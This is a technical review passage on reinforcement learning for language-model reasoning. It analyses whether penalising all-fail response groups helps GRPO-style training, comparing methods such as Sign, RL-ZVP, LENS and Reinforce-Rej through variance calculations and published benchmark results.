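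The result also holds only on average. Suppose a model gives wrong answer A 70 per cent of the time, wrong answer B 25 per cent and the correct answer 5 per cent, and each answer has its own adjustable score. A small penalty on A (a step of 0.1 on the scores) raises the correct answer's probability by about 2 per cent of its value. The same penalty on B lowers it by about 2.6 per cent, because the penalty mainly raises A's score, and A then takes probability from the correct answer as well as from B. Weighted by how often the model gives each wrong answer, the average effect is a gain of about 0.8 per cent.

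The example also shows why LENS might help. LENS would penalize A and reinforce B, and both changes raise the correct answer's probability. But they do so by flattening the distribution, which would favor any other rare answer just as much, whether right or wrong.

### The same direction with more noise

Averaged over all groups, Sign's update is $2\nabla p$. Subtracting the group mean gives $(1-1/G)\nabla p$, as derived earlier. The two average updates therefore point in the same direction for each prompt and give prompts the same relative weight. If Sign does better, the reason must be less noise, larger steps or some effect of the optimizer.

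Sign usually has more noise. Every response has an advantage of +1 or −1, even on a prompt where a failure is no surprise. If the log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses are about equally long, and much longer than their average, the ratio of the two noise variances at equal signal is

$$\frac{\text{Sign}}{\text{mean subtraction}} = \frac{G-1}{4G\,p(1-p)}$$

| Pass rate | Share of Sign's update from all-fail groups, $G=8$ | Noise ratio, $G=4$ | Noise ratio, $G=8$ |
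|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | 19 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 35% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.75 | 0.88 |

At a pass rate of 0.01 and a group size of eight, Sign would need about 22 times as many responses to estimate the direction equally well. It does better only at moderate pass rates, where few groups fail completely and the mean of a small group is a noisy baseline.

A smaller penalty can avoid most of this noise. Under the same assumption, the best constant baseline for a prompt is its true pass rate, which gives a penalty of $-p$ in an all-fail group. This multiplies the noise variance by $(G-1)/G$, the same improvement as adding one response to each group. Even the best uniform penalty therefore reduces the variance by only 12.5 per cent with groups of eight and 25 per cent with groups of four.

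When the pass rate is exactly zero, $\nabla p$ is zero too, and a uniform penalty contributes only noise. Some losses make it worse than that. If the trainer divides each response's loss by its length $L$, the average update from a penalty of −1 is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\Big] = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\Big]$$

This favors longer responses, whether or not they are any closer to being correct.

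### Sign on GSM8K

Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 200 steps with Sign and with a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. The MATH-500 results come from three of the models trained on GSM8K with each method:

| Test | Runs (GRPO / Sign) | GRPO | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, groups of 4 | 7 / 7 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, groups of 8 | 7 / 5 | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MATH-500, groups of 8 | 3 / 3 | 32.3% | 29.3% |
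| 200 GSM8K questions, 512-token limit | 1 / 1 | 85.3% | 93.2% |

With groups of four, the difference between Sign and GRPO is much larger than the variation between runs. Sign's worst run scored 64.6 per cent and GRPO's best scored 30.6. In one logged pair of runs, the share of all-fail groups fell from 70 to 10 per cent with Sign, while GRPO's rate of ties stayed about the same throughout.

Noise can't easily explain that difference. At the 69 per cent tie rate in the GRPO log, Sign has about twice as much noise variance for the same signal, by the same calculation. Step size doesn't explain it either. At a pass rate of 0.25, the average update is $2\nabla p$ with Sign and $1.43\nabla p$ with this version of GRPO. A third method, TASA, gives each response in a failed group only −1/4 and has an average update of $1.02\nabla p$, yet it reached 45.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that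 the important factor is whether failed groups contribute at all. The ranking fits that view, but the average updates don't explain why it would be true.

A better explanation may be what counted as a failure. The untrained model scored 25.5 per cent in the main evaluation but 81.4 per cent with a 512-token limit, and cut-off responses and missing answer markers could largely explain the gap. In the last row of the table, with a higher token limit and sampled responses, the GRPO model scored 85.3 per cent and Sign's lead over it fell from 45 points to 8. These models were presumably trained with groups of four, and the comparison uses only one model per method.

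Most of the 45 points therefore seems to come from learning to finish in time and mark the answer, not from learning to solve more problems. A penalty suits that kind of failure because, if nearly all the wrong responses have the same flaw, making them less likely removes the flaw, even if no correct response to that prompt has been sampled. This explanation of the gain is an inference, because Nie and colleagues don't report how many responses were cut off.

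Sign's lead with groups of eight is more relevant to ordinary training. All five Sign runs beat all seven GRPO runs, but one scored 93.6 per cent and the other four averaged 83.9, about two points above GRPO. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the GRPO models all scored between 32 and 33 per cent. The model from the best Sign run scored 43.4, but models from two other Sign runs scored only 21.4 and 23.2, despite having beaten GRPO on the training task.

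Weaker models may gain nothing. Qwen3.5-2B scored 17.4 per cent both before and after 200 steps with Sign. Nie and colleagues attribute this to pass rates near zero on most prompts, which fits the formula. But the larger model's starting score wasn't much higher, so low pass rates may not fully explain the result.

### Penalties that depend on confidence

RL-ZVP and LENS give unequal penalties, so they can push the model in a definite direction even when it never solves the prompt. That direction comes from the model's own confidence, not from information about the correct answer.

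In RL-ZVP, the entropy $H_t$ depends only on the text before token $t$. The earlier proof about baselines applies to each token separately, so the $H_t$ term has no effect on average. If every response is wrong, only the $H_{\max}$ term remains, and it acts like a reward of $-\alpha H_{\max}$ for the whole response. Leaving aside clipping and length effects, the update makes responses less likely if the model was very uncertain at any point in them. LENS does nearly the opposite, making confident responses less likely and hesitant ones more likely. Both papers report gains, so it is doubtful that either explanation fully accounts for them.

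Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with GRPO at the same number of responses and gradient steps. Over six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 31.1 to 33.9 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9 to 55.1 for the 8-billion-parameter one. They also removed parts of the method on the smaller model and averaged three of the benchmarks:

| Advantage in tied groups | Average accuracy |
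|---|---|
| Zero (GRPO) | 46.8% |
| Penalties for all-fail groups only | 47.3% |
| Rewards for all-pass groups only | 47.8% |
| Both, at +1 and −1 | 46.9% |
| Both, scaled by entropy | 49.9% |

Penalising failures alone gained half a point, which is too little to distinguish from variation between runs. Using +1 and −1 in tied groups, as Sign does, gained almost nothing. The full method gained three points, about two of which came from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems.

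The scaling factor matters as much as the entropy. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the averages were 46.8, 49.9, 48.2 and 45.8 per cent. Le and colleagues found a clear gain only within a narrow range, and they used the same benchmarks to find that range and to measure the gain. Many of the ±1 advantages were several times larger than those in the full method, so they may have failed because of their size rather than the lack of entropy scaling.

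The larger model provides better evidence for penalties. At first, nearly all its tied groups were failures, and accuracy rose steadily with RL-ZVP but dropped sharply early on with GRPO. One possible explanation is that Adam scales up noisy updates when only a few groups have a gradient, and additional gradients from failed groups would make those steps smaller. If so, a lower learning rate at the start might work as well, but Le and colleagues don't report testing that.

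Feng and colleagues trained on MATH plus one of two additional datasets, with groups of 16:

| Model and added data | Pass@1: GRPO / LENS | Pass@16: GRPO / LENS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DAPO (two runs) | 54.1 / 56.6 | 72.7 / 75.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, DAPO (two runs) | 67.1 / 68.6 | 82.7 / 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Numina (one run) | 56.9 / 58.6 | 82.8 / 83.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, Numina (one run) | 65.9 / 68.5 | 85.1 / 86.3 |

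LENS was ahead in every comparison. It changes the rewards of wrong responses in mixed groups as well as all-fail groups, so Feng and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Llama with the Numina data. Changing only all-fail groups raised pass@1 from 56.9 to 58.1 per cent, which was most of the gain from the full method.

That is surprisingly large for so weak a signal. The printed formula puts all rewards in a failed group of 16 between −1/16 and 0. After mean subtraction and scaling by 0.25, no advantage can exceed 0.016 in size. The smallest advantage in any mixed group of 16 is 0.26, at least 16 times as large. Small, consistent updates can add up, but this part of the evidence comes from one run, and a difference of 1.3 points could be chance.

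Lee, Lu and colleagues independently tested RL-ZVP and LENS in their ZPPO experiments and found smaller gains, with both methods performing close to the GRPO control. They trained small models on questions about images, so their results don't refute the mathematics results but do suggest that the gains depend on the setting.

### Penalties as part of the weight on hard prompts

Heckel and colleagues found that weightings that favour hard prompts helped when training began with almost no successes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which started at about 2.5 per cent accuracy, on Countdown and multiplication problems. Accuracy reached about 80 per cent with these weightings, compared with 74 per cent with GRPO, and three separate runs of Linear-R gave similar results. On two other tasks, where the models started at 30 to 40 per cent, the choice of weighting made no noticeable difference.

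Removing the penalty, by setting Plateau-R's advantages to zero in all-fail groups, made training less stable and lowered final accuracy. A smaller learning rate restored stability but not accuracy. Plateau-R without the penalty still beat GRPO, so part of its gain came from the mixed groups.

The effect of the penalty is hard to explain from the average update. At a pass rate of 0.01 and groups of 16, all-fail groups supply only about 5 per cent of Plateau-R's average update. The rest comes from groups with at least one success, where the weighting makes the advantages large. The penalty may have helped by keeping the model's responses varied, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

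The theory behind the weightings doesn't settle the matter. Heckel and colleagues model the growth of the pass rate as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,\omega(p)$$

where $\omega$ is the weight on a prompt and $\beta$ controls the step size. With a fixed total weight, the fastest choice is GRPO's, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If time spent at a low pass rate counts $1/p$ times as much, to reflect the cost of finding a success, the fastest choice is Sqrt-R's, $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$. The model assumes infinitely many responses per prompt, so no group ever fails completely. It supports more weight on rare successes but doesn't address penalties for groups without any.

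In a second experiment, Heckel and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K from a starting accuracy of 1.3 per cent. Failed prompts dominated the gradients of Linear-R and Plateau-R, so the researchers turned off the penalty for those prompts by setting their advantages to zero for the first 50 or 100 steps, depending on the batch size. Plateau-R then finished slightly ahead of GRPO.

### Evidence for leaving failures out

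Xiong and colleagues provide the main evidence against penalties. Their REINFORCE baseline uses rewards of 1 and −1 without subtracting a mean, which is the Sign advantage, and groups of four, as in the main experiment by Nie and colleagues. They trained two models on Numina-Math and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6% | 13.1% |
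| REINFORCE, rewards of ±1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| RAFT++, correct responses only | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Reinforce-Rej uses the same ±1 rewards but drops all-fail and all-pass groups. It outperformed REINFORCE by 2.5 points on the stronger model and 4.3 on the weaker one. The larger gap on the weaker model fits the noise calculation, since a model with lower pass rates has more failed groups.

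Xiong and colleagues then tested each change to REINFORCE separately on the Llama model. Dropping all-fail groups increased training reward the most, while dropping all-pass groups helped little. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring prompts on which every response fails, and that normalizing the rewards matters little.

One of the paper's comparisons doesn't fit that conclusion. Subtracting the group mean also gives every all-fail group a zero advantage, but the version that only did this earned no more reward than plain REINFORCE and drifted further from the starting model. If ignoring failures were enough, this version should have improved too. In the paper's formulas, GRPO differs from it only in dividing by the standard deviation. The comparison uses training curves for one model, without repeated runs, so it is stronger evidence that failed groups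 can do harm than it is for why GRPO succeeds.

The loss may have added to the harm. The printed version divides by response length, so penalties on failed groups also favor longer responses. The trainer also made more than one update on each batch, so some penalties applied to responses the model had already become less likely to give.

RAFT++, which uses no penalties, learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then its output became much less varied, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Penalties seem useful for keeping responses varied. But GRPO penalizes wrong responses only in mixed groups, so this result is no reason to extend penalties to groups without a success.

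### Penalties that reach correct responses

Penalising a wrong response can also lower the probability of a correct one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question, they sampled eight responses, made a single GRPO update from the same starting model, and checked how the log-probability of the correct responses had changed. For some questions it hardly rose, and for others it fell. When they removed the negative advantages, the log-probability of the correct responses rose much more on most of the affected questions.

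Wrong responses to the affected questions tended to be nearly right. Some contained mostly sound reasoning with a late error, and others gave the correct answer in the wrong format. Such a response shares many steps with a correct one, so penalising all its tokens equally also lowers the probability of those steps.

Deng and colleagues' method, NTHR, weakens the penalty on tokens closely related to the correct responses in the same group. They don't recommend removing penalties altogether. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without them lowered average accuracy by 1.3 per cent.

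All these measurements come from mixed groups, where the update also directly pushes up the probability of correct responses. An all-fail group lacks that push, and NTHR has no correct response to compare the tokens with. The risk is therefore probably greater there, although Deng and colleagues didn't measure it. Their finding doesn't contradict the pass@$G$ theorem, which averages over every wrong response the model could give. As in the example with three answers, penalties can help the correct answer on average even if a penalty on a particular mistake hurts it.

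### What could separate the cases

The size of the penalty probably explains some of the disagreement. The noise calculation favors a penalty about equal to the pass rate. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, that is a tenth of Sign's penalty on the same scale. RL-ZVP's gains disappeared when its scaling factor was too large, and LENS uses a very weak signal. A running baseline for each prompt would adjust the penalty automatically, reducing it almost to zero on prompts the model never solves.

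The cause of the failures may matter more. If responses fail because they run too long or omit a marker, a penalty can remove a flaw that affects responses to many prompts. If the model lacks the idea needed to solve the problem, the penalty moves probability from one wrong approach to another. If the reference answer is wrong, the penalty makes correct responses less likely. Xiong and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per response, 16 times the limit in the main experiment by Nie and colleagues, so cut-off responses probably made up a smaller share of the failures that Xiong and colleagues penalised.

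Larger groups also reduce the possible benefit, because they are less likely to fail entirely and their mean is a better baseline. Sign's lead over GRPO fell from 45 points with groups of four to 4 points with groups of eight. The two sets of runs also had different token limits and batch settings, so group size may not account for the whole change.

Penalties are also safer on responses sampled from the current policy. Once a token is unlikely, pushing it down further barely changes how often the model produces it, but the gradient on its score stays close to its maximum. Feng and colleagues cite Arnal and colleagues (2025), who found that weakening the negative signal helped when the responses came from an older policy. Clipping limits this effect within a batch, but it can still build up over many batches.

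An experiment could test these explanations by leaving mixed groups unchanged and varying only the penalty in all-fail groups, for example from 0 to −0.05 and −0.5. It would need a generous token limit and models that already use the required answer format. The researchers could first sample each prompt several hundred times, then report results separately for prompts with rare successes and prompts with none. An improvement only on prompts with rare successes would support the pass@$G$ argument. If penalties helped equally on both, that would suggest a general effect on the model's output or the optimizer.
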